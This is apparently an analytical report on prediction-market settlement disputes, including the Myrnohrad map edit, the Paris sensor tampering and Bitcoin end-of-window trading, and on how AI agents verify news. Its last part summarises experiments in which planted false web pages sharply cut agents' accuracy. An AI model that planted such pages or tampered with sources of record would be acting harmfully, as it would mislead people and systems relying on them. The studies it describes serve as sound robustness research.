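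### A "permanent" peace with Iran

Less than two weeks after the Strategy vote, Polymarket traders were arguing over a contract on whether the United States and Iran would agree to a "permanent peace deal" by 15 June 2026. The Block covered the dispute in *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). To qualify, an agreement had to state explicitly that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease", or otherwise clearly signal a lasting end to them. Temporary agreements did not qualify, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets' Settlement Problem*.

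On 14 June, President Donald Trump wrote that the deal with Iran was "now complete", and Iran's Supreme National Security Council later confirmed that the two countries had finalized a memorandum of understanding. Bloomberg Tax's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026) describes the resulting confusion, in which some traders believed they had won but payouts remained unresolved. Trading on whether and when the countries would make peace totaled $345 million, of which the 15 June contract accounted for more than $120 million.

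Supporters of Yes could point to official statements from both governments that they had a deal, and to public descriptions of it as a permanent end to military operations. The word "or" in the rules also supported their case, because an agreement stating that hostilities "have ended" seems to meet the test without any promise about the future.

Opponents had good evidence that the agreement was only a step toward peace. It included a 60-day ceasefire and left Iran's nuclear program and the sanctions for later talks. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, calls it an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. According to the rules of a later contract, which Struct reproduces, the process would end under clause 14 of the memorandum in a "final deal" endorsed by the United Nations Security Council. It is hard to see how an agreement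 that left the final deal for later could be permanent.

Two days after the deadline, Trump told reporters that "if I don't like it, we'll go back to shooting at them". The remark supports the No side's view of the deal but does not change what the document contained on 15 June. By then, more than 99% of the voting power had backed Yes, though voting was still open. Struct later listed the contract, which had $144 million traded, at 100% Yes, so it almost certainly paid out as Yes.

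The verdict looks doubtful because temporary agreements were excluded, though it is less clearly wrong than the one on Strategy. The more serious problem is that nobody can observe permanence by a deadline. A question writer has to replace it with something visible, such as a clause in a published text with no expiry date. The time zone also matters. Struct's contract rules date the announcement to 14 June and The Block dates it to 15 June, which would have started another argument if the deadline had been a day earlier.

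Struct also reproduces the rules of a follow-up contract on whether representatives of both countries would physically sign the same deal by 30 June. Electronic signatures did not count. The two sides could sign separate copies as long as both copies showed acceptance of the same agreement, and small differences in translation did not matter. Evidence could settle this question much more easily, but the question is less interesting because countries can sign an agreement and resume fighting a week later. A writer who wants to know about peace may need several narrow questions, including one on whether either side attacks the other in the following year.

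### Whether a model can foresee disputes

If bad wording causes disputes, a careful reader should be able to predict which contracts will be disputed. Wen and colleagues tested this with four language models, using 549 disputed Polymarket markets and 549 randomly chosen undisputed ones. Each model saw the rules and timestamps, along with 12 worked examples, and predicted whether a dispute would follow, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

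Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate model, at 57%, followed by DeepSeek-V3.1 at 54%, Qwen-Max at 47% and GPT-4o at 40%. Claude flagged 34% of the disputed markets, and 63% of the markets it flagged had been disputed.

Even the best result would be of little use on a real platform, where disputes are rare. The researchers found 558 disputed markets among 140,582. Claude wrongly flagged about 20% of the undisputed markets in the test. At the same rates, it would flag about 28,000 markets on the whole platform, and fewer than 200 of them would be disputed.

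Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from outside developments, such as changing facts, conflicting reports and late official confirmation, and that the clarity of the rules is not decisive. The Strategy contracts partly support this conclusion. The rules for 31 May, 30 June and 31 December had the same wording, but only the May contract led to a dispute, because of when Strategy sold and filed.

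But the wording still matters. Every contract in the series had the same gap, and the sale in late May exposed it. The writer could have prevented the main argument by adding one sentence on whether a later disclosure counted. In the suit case, the wording was an even larger part of the problem.

The test also mixed different kinds of dispute. If most disputed markets involved premature answers, as the UMA votes suggest, a model that flags vague language would miss many of them. Sports made up 31.5% of the disputed markets, and a question like "who won the race" is not vague. GPT-4o scored well below chance, which suggests that it relied on features that were more common in undisputed markets. Trading volume, which the models did not see, may also matter, since people have more reason to dispute a market when more money is at stake. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones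 might do better.

A more promising use of a model is to ask it for specific events that would make the rules give two answers. For the Strategy contract, an easy example is that the company sells on 30 May and announces the sale on 1 June. The writer can then add a rule for that case without knowing how likely it is. Wen and colleagues did not test this approach.

### Clarifications after trading begins

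Question writers can't foresee every case, so platforms add explanations to questions that are already open. Polymarket calls these "additional context". According to its documentation, they are rare, voters should consider them, and they cannot change the fundamental intent of the question.

An early clarification can prevent a lot of trouble. If Polymarket had announced in the first week of the suit contract that a tie was unnecessary, traders could have adjusted their bets, and nobody would yet have known which side the announcement would favor. Liu and colleagues recommend timely clarifications, along with explicit sources, cutoff times and rules for edge cases, to reduce ambiguity before settlement.

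When the same kind of note is published after the event, it determines who gets paid. Polymarket published its note on Strategy when the filing was already public and Yes shares were trading far above their earlier price. Polymarket may have believed it was only explaining what the rules had always meant, but to someone who had just bought Yes at 76 cents, the note was a new rule. A buyer in that position would naturally be suspicious, even if nobody at the platform has a stake in the result.

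UMA's voters have the final say in theory, but according to Galaxy they treat Polymarket's clarifications as binding and have never overturned one. The trader willo2 also complained that voters were "forced to ratify" the note even if they thought the outcome ridiculous. Galaxy and willo2 both lost money on the verdict, but the 98.6% vote is consistent with their claim. If they are right, Polymarket effectively decided the question when it published the note.

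Galaxy proposes that platforms fix the criteria when a market opens, label each market as based on either the event or its confirmation, and forbid later notes from changing the standard of evidence. The label is a good idea and takes almost no effort to add. A complete ban on clarifications would work less well, because if the platform doesn't fill a real gap in the criteria, voters will, perhaps less consistently.

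A reasonable way to tell whether a note only clarifies a question's rules is to apply the rules with and without it to everything already known. If the answer changes, the note is a ruling, and whoever issues it should give reasons and allow an appeal. AI developers have an easier option, which is to keep the old and new wordings as separate questions and score each forecast against the wording the forecaster saw.

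### The Strategy question, rewritten

The left column below shows the wording of the Strategy contract, and the middle column shows a version that evidence could have settled after the sale in May.

| Original | Replacement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "MicroStrategy" | Strategy Inc., formerly MicroStrategy, or any company it controls | The company has changed its name and could sell through a subsidiary |
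| "sells any of its Bitcoin" | Transfers ownership of any amount of bitcoin to an outside party for payment. Loans, collateral and transfers between its own wallets do not count | A transfer on the blockchain can look like a sale |
| "by 11:59 PM ET on the date specified in the title" | The sale takes place after this question opens and by 11:59 p.m. New York time on 31 May 2026. The date of the sale counts, even if Strategy discloses it later | The original had no start date and no rule for late disclosure |
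| "information from MSTR and on-chain data" | Strategy's filings with the SEC decide the answer | The original named two sources without ranking them |
| "a consensus of credible reporting will also be used" | If the filings leave the answer unclear on 31 August 2026, a public statement by Strategy decides | "Also" does not explain when the fallback applies |
| "Otherwise, this market will resolve to 'No'" | Answer Yes once a filing reports a qualifying sale. Answer No only once filings cover the whole window and report none | Silence on the deadline is not evidence that no sale took place |
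| No rule | If neither the filings nor a statement settles the matter by 31 August, the question is undecidable. Pay 50 cents per share, and do not use the result as a label | A filing might give only a period that runs past the deadline |

Under the new wording, the question resolves as Yes on the day the 1 June filing appears. The new wording keeps "any" because it worked in the original. The 32 bitcoins sold were a tiny fraction of the company's holdings, but nobody argued that the sale was too small to count.

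The rewrite has a drawback. If Strategy had sold nothing, traders might have waited weeks for a filing that covered the last days of May. During that time, the company's employees would know the answer and other traders would not. A platform could reasonably avoid this by asking whether Strategy would publicly disclose a sale by 31 May. That question is just as clear, and its answer is No. It works well for people running a market who want to pay out quickly, but the version in the table is better for a developer who wants a model to learn when the sale took place.

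## Choosing a source of record and protecting it

SEC filings by the company Strategy are a good source of record because it has to publish them and faces penalties for lying in them. Most questions have no source as reliable, so their writers have to depend on a map, a newspaper, a sensor or a data company. Once they name that source, anyone with money at stake knows what to influence.

### One source, a ranked list or a consensus

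| Rule | Speed | Clarity | Exposure to a single error | Room for argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One named source | Fast, once it publishes | High | Complete | Small, unless the source is vague |
| Ranked list | Fast, if the top source publishes | High, if the rules define when to move down the list | Nearly complete, because the top source usually decides | Whether the top source has failed |
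| "A consensus of credible reporting" | Slow | Low | Small, if reporters checked independently | Who is credible, how many must agree, and by when |

Relying on a single source works best when that source creates the fact it reports. A central bank's announcement of its interest rate is the decision itself, so other sources can only repeat it. A think tank that maps a war only observes the fighting, usually from far away, and can be wrong.

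Polymarket has used all three rules. Its contracts on the daily high temperature in Paris relied on one weather station, as reported by the website Wunderground (rules reproduced by Struct). A contract on whether Russia would capture all of Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, used a ranked list. The map from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, came first, and resolvers could use the Ukrainian map DeepStateMap if ISW's was "rendered unavailable" (Struct). The Strategy contracts allowed a consensus of credible reporting.

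A ranked list of this kind protects against a missing source but not against a wrong one. Suppose each of three sources is wrong on 2% of questions. The list is also wrong about 2% of the time, because a map with a mistake in it is still available. If the answer instead needs two of the three to agree, and their errors are independent, the error rate is

3(0.02)²(0.98) + (0.02)³ ≈ 0.0012,

or about 0.12%. Most of that gain disappears if the sources copy one another. A writer can get much of the benefit of a consensus, with less argument, by naming three outlets and requiring two of them to confirm the event from their own reporting.

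### When influencing a source pays

Suppose a trader holds Q contracts that each pay $1, and some act would raise the chance of a favorable verdict by d. The act is profitable on average if

Q × d > c,

where c is its cost, including the expected cost of getting caught. Contracts on unlikely outcomes are cheap, so Q can be large even for someone with little money. At half a cent each, $100 buys 20,000 contracts. The danger is therefore greatest when nearly everyone considers the answer settled and one small change to the source would reverse it.

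### An edit to a war map

Polymarket users bet $1.3 million on whether Russia would take Myrnohrad by November 15, 2025. A Yes bet could return a profit of as much as 33,000%, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. Shortly before the contract resolved, someone at the Institute for the Study of War edited its map to show Russian control of a key intersection. Polymarket paid the Yes side, but by the next morning the advance had disappeared from the map, and Ukraine was still fighting for the town.

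Polymarket users complained on X, and the press reported the story. The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms that someone made an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" on the night of 15–16 November and that staff removed it before the next day's work began. On 18 November, ISW removed a researcher's name from its map credits and website. A source told Responsible Statecraft that ISW had fired the researcher, but ISW did not confirm this. No public evidence shows that whoever made the edit had placed a bet.

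The accounts also disagree about the time. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* puts the change just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, which was early morning in Washington and many hours before the night ISW gives. The difference could matter because a sister contract for 21 November had a deadline of 11:59 p.m. New York time, according to Struct. If the earlier contract had the same deadline, an edit after midnight came too late to count.

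Under the sister contract's rules, a brief error on the map was enough to win. The intersection counted as captured if the map shaded any part of it red by the deadline, regardless of any later loss of control. That is reasonable if Russia retreats, because it would still have captured the place, but the rules treated a correction to the map the same way.

ISW has since begun marking its map as in progress while staff are editing it and as final when they finish. It told 404 Media that it objects to people using its maps for betting and that "we emphatically do not give consent." Meduza (2025) reported that DeepState, whose map was the fallback, had likewise accused Polymarket of using its data for real-time gambling. By then Polymarket had nearly 100 open contracts on the war, with almost $100 million at stake. ISW's normal review was adequate for readers following the war, but although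 ISW removed the error within hours, the contract had already paid out.

### Threats over a missile report

On 10 March 2026, an Iranian missile hit a wooded area outside Beit Shemesh, near Jerusalem, and hurt nobody. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported the impact in a short post. Traders had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. The betting contract excluded missiles that Israel intercepted, so traders who had bet No needed the impact to have come from interception debris.

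*Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (Fabian, 2026) describes what followed. Strangers emailed Fabian to ask for a correction, politely at first. Fabian told one of them that the military had confirmed a warhead and that the video showed a much larger explosion than a fragment would cause. Someone then circulated a fake screenshot in which Fabian appeared to agree that Israel had intercepted the missile. A trader offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian to change the report.

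From 15 March, a person using the name Haim sent Fabian threats on WhatsApp that included details about his family and a series of deadlines. Haim claimed that the report would cost a group of traders $900,000 and that they would spend at least as much "to finish you". The Washington Post reviewed one of these messages for a report that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also published. Fabian went to the police and did not change the story. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved.

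Fabian noticed the pressure after finding that some of the people asking questions on X were Polymarket traders. He does not say in his account how the contract was finally resolved. NDTV reports that traders bet more than $7 million while disputing whether the strike counted.

The rules that Fabian quotes do not name The Times of Israel or any of its reporters. When few journalists cover an event, one of them can become the source of record without anyone choosing them. A rule that relies on credible reporting can therefore expose a reporter, without warning, to the same pressure as a rule that names them.

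### A temperature spike at a Paris airport

Météo-France, the French weather service, runs an automatic station at Charles de Gaulle airport. The station's temperature readings jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April 2026 and by 5°C on the evening of 15 April. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that on the 15th the temperature reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and began to fall, then rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while humidity fell sharply.

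Traders and weather enthusiasts on a French forum noticed the jumps, as did Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather insurance at the airport. Hallali reported them to Météo-France. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found no other station in the area had recorded the spike, according to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Météo-France told DL News that it had filed a police complaint about tampering, based on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and on the sensor data. Police were still investigating in late April, and the method was not publicly known.

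Traders bet about $1.4 million on the contracts for the two days. One trader staked $119 against a high of 18°C on 15 April and made $21,398. If each winning share paid $1, the trader paid about 0.55 cents a share, which implied a more than 99% chance of 18°C. Polymarket paid out the suspect bets, according to King & Spalding's *K&S’s client alert is referenced in a profile examining the investigation* (2026).

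The rules for the following day's contract, as Struct reproduces them, excluded any revision made after Wunderground finalized the data. Under such a rule, Météo-France could not change the outcome by later withdrawing its reading.

From 19 April, Polymarket used the station at Le Bourget, another Paris airport. But Struct's *Will the highest temperature in Paris be 18°C on April 19?* shows that the result still depended on a single station. The change removed a compromised sensor but didn't make the design any safer. It may also have moved the risk to pilots at a second airport, since, according to Hallali, air traffic controllers use these readings for takeoffs and landings.

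### How traders moved the price of Bitcoin

In the three cases above, someone changed or tried to change the record of an event, but traders can also change the event itself. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied a Polymarket contract that paid $1 if the price of Bitcoin was at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. Its source of record was Chainlink, an oracle network that combines prices from many exchanges. A trader with a position in the contract could buy or sell Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push the final price above or below the starting price.

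The researchers compared the eight weeks after the contract launched on 12 February 2026 with a period in 2025, before Polymarket offered any contract of this type. They measured trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, in ten-second steps. Net order flow, the difference between what traders bought and sold, was about 50% higher in the final ten seconds than it would have been under the 2025 pattern. In the roughly 6% of contracts where the odds were still near even, the jump was about 3.9 times as large as in the others. About a quarter of the price movement in those near-even contracts reversed within ten seconds.

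The reversal is good evidence that the trades were not based on real news, because a price change caused by news would not normally reverse. Large trades made for other reasons can also cause brief reversals, but we would not expect them to cluster in contracts whose outcome a small price change could still decide.

Dai and colleagues looked for individual cases by dividing each period's net order flow in the last ten seconds by its typical flow earlier in the same five minutes. They classed the top tenth, 1,613 periods, as manipulated. When market prices implied at least a 90% chance for one side and the late trading went against it, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. These figures probably overstate the effect of deliberate manipulation, because a burst of trading that large would often reverse the result even if real news caused it.

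The estimate of who profited needs similar caution. The researchers labeled 821 wallets as manipulators because each traded in at least five manipulated periods and made at least $2,000 in them. Together these wallets gained $8.2 million in those periods, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. But selecting wallets for their profits guarantees that the group looks profitable, and among 243,000 wallets some will have been lucky. The group roughly broke even in normal periods, which is stronger evidence, but luck in the selected periods could produce that pattern too.

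One innocent explanation for the late Bitcoin trades is hedging. A dealer who has sold many Up contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises, and can offset that risk by buying Bitcoin. But the late trades overturned results that had been almost certain. When one side is almost certain to win, a small change in Bitcoin's price barely affects the contract's value, so the dealer has little to hedge. Dealers' exposure also built up gradually over the five minutes, while the Bitcoin trades came at the very end.

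Polymarket then changed the rule, which provided a better test. From 14 August 2026, the contract used average prices over 60 seconds. If a trader raises the price by x for the last 10 seconds, the average rises by only 10x/60, or a sixth of x. Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change began with 79 days under the new rule:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Extra order flow in the final ten seconds, relative to 2025 | 30% | 13% |
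| How often a side with at least a 90% chance lost when late trading opposed it | 27.1% | 2.5% |
| The same side's losses in normal periods | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Profit of 921 suspected manipulators in manipulated periods | $7.4 million | $8,000 |

The last row exaggerates the change, because a group chosen for its past winnings would probably have done worse anyway, and only 323 of the wallets kept trading. The other rows do not depend on choosing winners. The extra trading in near-even contracts also disappeared, and the researchers found little sign that manipulators had spread their trades over the full minute.

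A longer contract also helps. Polymarket's 15-minute contract used the same kind of single closing price, but it raised order flow in the final ten seconds by only about 7%, with no detectable reversal. In the researchers' model, n ordinary trades happen before the manipulator can act, and a push matters only if buying and selling have nearly balanced. The chance of that is 1/2 with one trade and (1 − π²)/2 with two, where π is the probability that a trade comes from someone who knows the asset's value. The chance falls to zero as n grows.

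### Wallets attributed to Satoshi Nakamoto

A source of record can also be one company's opinion. Arkham, a company that analyzes blockchains, labels certain wallets as belonging to Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, whose early coins have apparently never moved. One Polymarket contract is a bet on whether any wallet with that label will send or swap coins between 9 January and 31 December 2026.

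Two people had proposed Yes by 6 December, and challengers disputed both proposals, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026). The contract was still unsettled. An earlier version of the question was also settled using Arkham's labels. Accrue's *Will Satoshi move any Bitcoin by ___?* lists that version with $44.2 million in trading.

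Three separate claims are involved:

- **Coins left a particular wallet.** Anyone can check this on the blockchain.
- **Arkham labeled the wallet as Nakamoto's at the time.** A saved copy of Arkham's page can show this.
- **The wallet belongs to Nakamoto.** Arkham infers this, and outsiders have no way to confirm it.

The contract depends on the transfer and Arkham's label, but most people who read its title will think it is about Nakamoto. If the coins moved, Arkham would have a reason to doubt its label, since a wallet that had been inactive for over 15 years would suddenly have an active owner. Arkham would then be reconsidering the label just when the payout depended on it.

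EconoTimes reports that a transfer does not count if Arkham removes the label or attributes the wallet to someone else. An earlier copy of the rules on Struct has no such exception, so Polymarket may have added it after trading began. The exception guards against someone getting Arkham to label their own wallet as Nakamoto's and then moving a coin. But it also lets Arkham cancel a qualifying transfer after the fact, and an Arkham employee who had bet No would profit from doing so.

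It would be safer to publish a list of wallet addresses when the question opens and ask whether coins leave any of them. Arkham could help compile the list but would have no role after that. The question's title should refer to the listed wallets, and an AI developer should not use a Yes as a label for the claim "Nakamoto moved bitcoin".

### What authentication adds

Several techniques can show where a record came from and whether anyone has changed it. Most rely on a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. A publisher signs a file by combining its hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

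Many organizations' mail servers sign outgoing email automatically. The fake reply from Fabian circulated as a screenshot, which carries no signature. Anyone who really had the email could have produced the original file, and others could have checked its signature against the public key of the newspaper's mail server.

Content credentials are signed records of how an image, video or other file was made. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for them. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record that includes the device or software that made the file, any edits it logged, and a hash of the content. A viewer's software then checks that the hash still matches and that the signature comes from a recognized issuer.

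A trusted timestamp proves that a file existed by a certain time, though the file may be older. To get one, a user sends the file's hash to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both.

**Archived snapshots.** An archive keeps a copy that neither side of a dispute controls. After the Paris trader deleted the Polymarket account, NPR found the account's bets in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine.

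**Web proofs.** A browser and a secure website share secret keys, which let the browser check that nobody altered the page on its way. The user can't use these keys to prove to anyone else what the website sent, because anyone who holds them could forge a record of the visit. Systems such as TLSNotary divide the browser's keys between the user and an independent notary, who then signs a statement about what the website sent. The user and the notary could forge the page only by working together.

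These methods work best in combination. Someone who wanted to prove what ISW's map showed at the deadline could take the following steps:

1. Save a screenshot and the map's underlying data, because the shading on an interactive map often loads separately from the page.
2. Calculate the hash of each file.
3. Get a timestamp for the hashes before the deadline passes.
4. Make a web proof of the data. The contract's link led to ArcGIS, a mapping service with many customers, so the proof would name ArcGIS as the sender. ISW's own website would have to confirm that the map was its own.
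5. Ask the Internet Archive to save the page, and check that its copy includes the shading.
6. Give everything to a reviewer, who recalculates the hashes, checks the signatures and compares the archived copy.

This evidence could have settled the disagreement over when the edit appeared. It would also have proved that ISW's map showed a Russian advance, even though Russia did not hold the intersection. Authentication shows where a record came from and whether it has been altered, but not whether its content is true. A signed reading from the Paris thermometer would still have been 21.9°C, and a camera with valid credentials can photograph a fake document on a screen.

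A message from the right account or signed with the right key can still mislead if someone has stolen the key or taken over the account. Before the HBO documentary on Bitcoin's inventor, a long-dormant X account posted false evidence about the film, and Rahman and colleagues list hijacked accounts among the tricks people used. A reader who checked only the account's name and history would have found nothing wrong.

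A missing signature proves very little, because most genuine photographs have no content credentials and many websites remove credentials when users upload images. A signature that fails verification is more informative. It shows that the file or its credentials changed after signing, but the change may only have been cropping or compression.

### Rules that protect a source

**Averaging over a window** can work well for prices, as the Bitcoin contract shows. It would help with temperatures too, since a daily high depends on a single reading. A false 5°C spike lasting half an hour would raise the day's average by only about 0.1°C. But using the average changes the question, and people may care more about the high. In that case, the writer could use the median of the highs at three stations.

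**A snapshot taken at a fixed time protects the record from later edits to the source.** But if manipulators know the time in advance, they can target it, as they could with Bitcoin's single closing price. For prices, Dai and colleagues suggest choosing the closing time at random as an alternative to averaging. For a map or report, the snapshot should capture the version the publisher has marked as final. A contract that used only ISW's final maps would have ignored the overnight edit.

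**The rules should allow time for corrections.** Waiting one day before payment would have been enough to catch the Myrnohrad error. If the source was wrong at the deadline, the rules should accept its correction, but they should ignore anything that happened afterward. Waiting also gives people longer to demand a false correction, which is what Fabian's harassers wanted, so a correction should count only if the publisher explains it and points to evidence.

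Waiting for two sources on every question is slow, so a faster rule is to wait for a second source only when the named source reverses an outcome that seemed almost certain. In Paris, a comparison with nearby stations would have revealed the spike the same evening. The second source must have its own observations, since Wunderground and Météo-France would both have shown the reading from the same thermometer.

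**Platforms should limit the money that depends on a fragile source.** By the formula above, tampering does not pay if Q × d is always smaller than c. If corrupting a sensor costs someone $5,000, including the risk of arrest, and makes a favorable verdict certain, no group working together should be able to win more than $5,000. Dai and colleagues list a cap on individual positions as a possible remedy, but a trader can evade it by opening many wallets. A cap on a contract's total open interest is harder to evade. Platforms would have to guess c, and they should guess low, because the Paris bet made over $21,000 from a stake of $119.

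AI developers can set a similar limit on how many training labels, or how large a payment by an agent, can depend on one sensor, map or reporter. They should also count related contracts together, because the same reading can decide a dozen questions.

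## Gathering evidence from a web full of generated text

Many claims have no designated source of record, so an AI agent has to check them by searching the web. Suppose an agent that manages a manufacturer's purchasing finds an article reporting that a supplier has filed for bankruptcy. If the report is true, the agent should move the manufacturer's orders to another supplier. To find out, it has to recognize that its training data can't contain the answer, write a search query, pick pages from the results, read them and weigh them against one another. Then it has to answer or report that it can't tell.

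### Deciding to search

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Shortly before 9 a.m. New York time that day, Wired asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with the AI search service Perplexity, why the US had done this. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes ChatGPT as replying "That didn't happen". Wired's article, *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, reports that Claude also denied it at first, but then searched the web, listed ten news sources and summarized the morning's events.

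Wired called such errors "expected behavior" for models whose training data ends before the event. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) disputes this. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, and Claude's ten sources show the news was searchable on the first morning. The likelier cause is routing, the automatic step that determines whether a question needs a web search. Searches cost money and take time, so chatbots skip them for questions that seem answerable from training data. Perplexity, whose chatbot also denied the capture, told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud".

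In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how much search affects chatbots' accuracy on news questions. Over 14 days in February 2026, they generated 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC News stories in six languages and put them to six chatbots. On the questions about the US and Canada, accuracy was 89–97% with search and 51–61% without it. Guessing would score 20%. Across all six languages, Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 95.6%, and GPT-5 scored 85.0%.

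An agent would probably do worse, because nobody gives it a list of possible answers. When the researchers removed the answer choices from one day's questions, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. The questions also stated the date, and search was turned on, so the test largely avoided the routing problem behind the Maduro denials.

Models that answer from memory differ greatly in how often they refuse questions about events after their training data. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), refusal rates for such questions ranged from 13% for a small Gemma model to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A refusal is better than an outdated answer, such as that the boxer George Foreman, who died in March 2025, is still alive. *CANDY* (2025), a test on Chinese misinformation, found that models acknowledged their knowledge cutoff less than 30% of the time on average. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's fact-checking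 accuracy was 70% on claims from before 2024 but 49% on claims too recent for its training data.

### Writing the query

A query can assume the thing the agent is supposed to check. Suzgun and colleagues changed one fact in each of 100 questions about real news. For example, they asked about the survivors of an avalanche when the article had described the victims. Four chatbots that scored 88–96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% and 70% on these. GPT-5 did worst, accepting the false premise 64% of the time.

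Noticing a false premise did not guarantee a correct answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% of the false premises but answered only 46% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 flagged fewer (59%) but answered 70% correctly, because its searches often found the true facts anyway. The researchers designed these questions to mislead, so the scores don't measure how often chatbots fail in ordinary use. They do suggest that an agent should search for the supplier's name and "court filings" rather than "why did the supplier go bankrupt", which assumes that the bankruptcy happened.

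The language of the search also affects accuracy. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, with an average accuracy of 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other languages. In one case, a BBC Hindi article put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but the chatbots answered with the 10–12% given in English-language sources. The English figure may be accurate for what it measures, but the question was about the figure in the Hindi report. The researchers sent all queries from servers in the United States, which may have made English results more likely.

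Mistakes of this kind were common. Of 1,497 errors across all languages, 39% happened because the chatbot found nothing useful and 33% because it found a related source with different details. Only 3% happened because it misread the right source.

### Which pages rank first

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, simulated what happens to search results as AI-generated pages accumulate. They used Google to collect ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions. A language model then combined material from those pages into new articles optimized for search engines, and the researchers added the articles one at a time until each question had 20 of them. Generated articles then made up 67% of the pool and about 80% of the top ten results, whether BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, or a language model ranked the pages.

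The final answers stayed about 68% to 71% accurate throughout, partly because the generated articles were correct more often than the pages they drew on (67% compared with 52%). A developer who monitored only accuracy would not notice that most of the top results now repeated material from the same ten pages. Agreement among those results was therefore much weaker evidence than it seemed.

Yu and colleagues ran a second simulation with misleading pages. With BM25, these pages made up 19% of the top ten by the end, and answer accuracy fell from 68% to 66%. The language-model ranker kept nearly all of them out. They did not simulate an expert attacker, who might get more pages through.

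Neural retrievers, which are search systems that compare numerical representations of meaning, can also rank a generated passage above a human one that says the same thing. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested retrievers on human and generated versions of the same texts. Retrievers without supervised training did not consistently rank either version higher. Training them on MS MARCO, a widely used collection of search questions, consistently moved generated text up the rankings. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) proposes that this happens because retrievers learn to treat superficial features of a text as signs of relevance. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) found that keyword search did not consistently rank either kind of text higher.

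If training causes the bias, different training data could probably reduce it, but someone running an agent usually can't control how a search company trains its system. A simpler precaution is to exclude pages the agent itself has published. Simulations in *RAG Collapse* (2026) suggest that a system's answers get worse when it retrieves articles it wrote.

### What one false page can do

Two experiments from 2026 measured how agents respond to a single false page among many true ones. For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, inventing the people, companies and laws so that models could not answer from memory. Each agent answered 587 questions ten times with ordinary search results and ten times with a plausible but false article at the top of the first results.

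In one example, at least four articles gave the maximum fine under a law as $2.5 million, and a false article gave it as $8.7 million. GPT-4o had been instructed to be skeptical and compare sources, but it read only the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence.

*DRNOISE* (2026) covers 100 tasks in which no true document states the answer. For example, to find out which supplier met two conditions, an agent had to combine certificates with delivery records. Either of two separate sets of records was enough to work out the answer. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking document that directly stated a wrong answer.

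| Experiment | Model | Accuracy without the false page | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Ozgur | GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| Shah and Ozgur | o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| Shah and Ozgur | o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| Shah and Ozgur | GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| *DRNOISE* | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| *DRNOISE* | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| *DRNOISE* | MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| *DRNOISE* | GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

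People could still answer the questions despite the false article. Using the same search tool on 50 of Shah and Ozgur's questions, they scored 98% without the article and 93% with it. The sample is small, and some people may have remembered answers because they saw each question under both conditions, but the gap between 93% and 18% is too large for that to explain.

Conflicting evidence did not make the agents search more. GPT-5 used its search and reading tools about 6.6 times per question with the false article and 6.5 times without it. In the *DRNOISE* tasks, GPT-5.4 searched an average of 4.5 times when the false document was present and 7.1 times when it was absent. It found a complete set of records in 16% of tasks with the false document, compared with 45% without it.

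The *DRNOISE* researchers use a simple model to show why stopping early does so much damage. Suppose an agent needs m more searches to refute a false page. Before each search, there is a probability s that it stops and accepts the page's answer. The probability that it ends with the false answer is

1 − (1 − s)^m.

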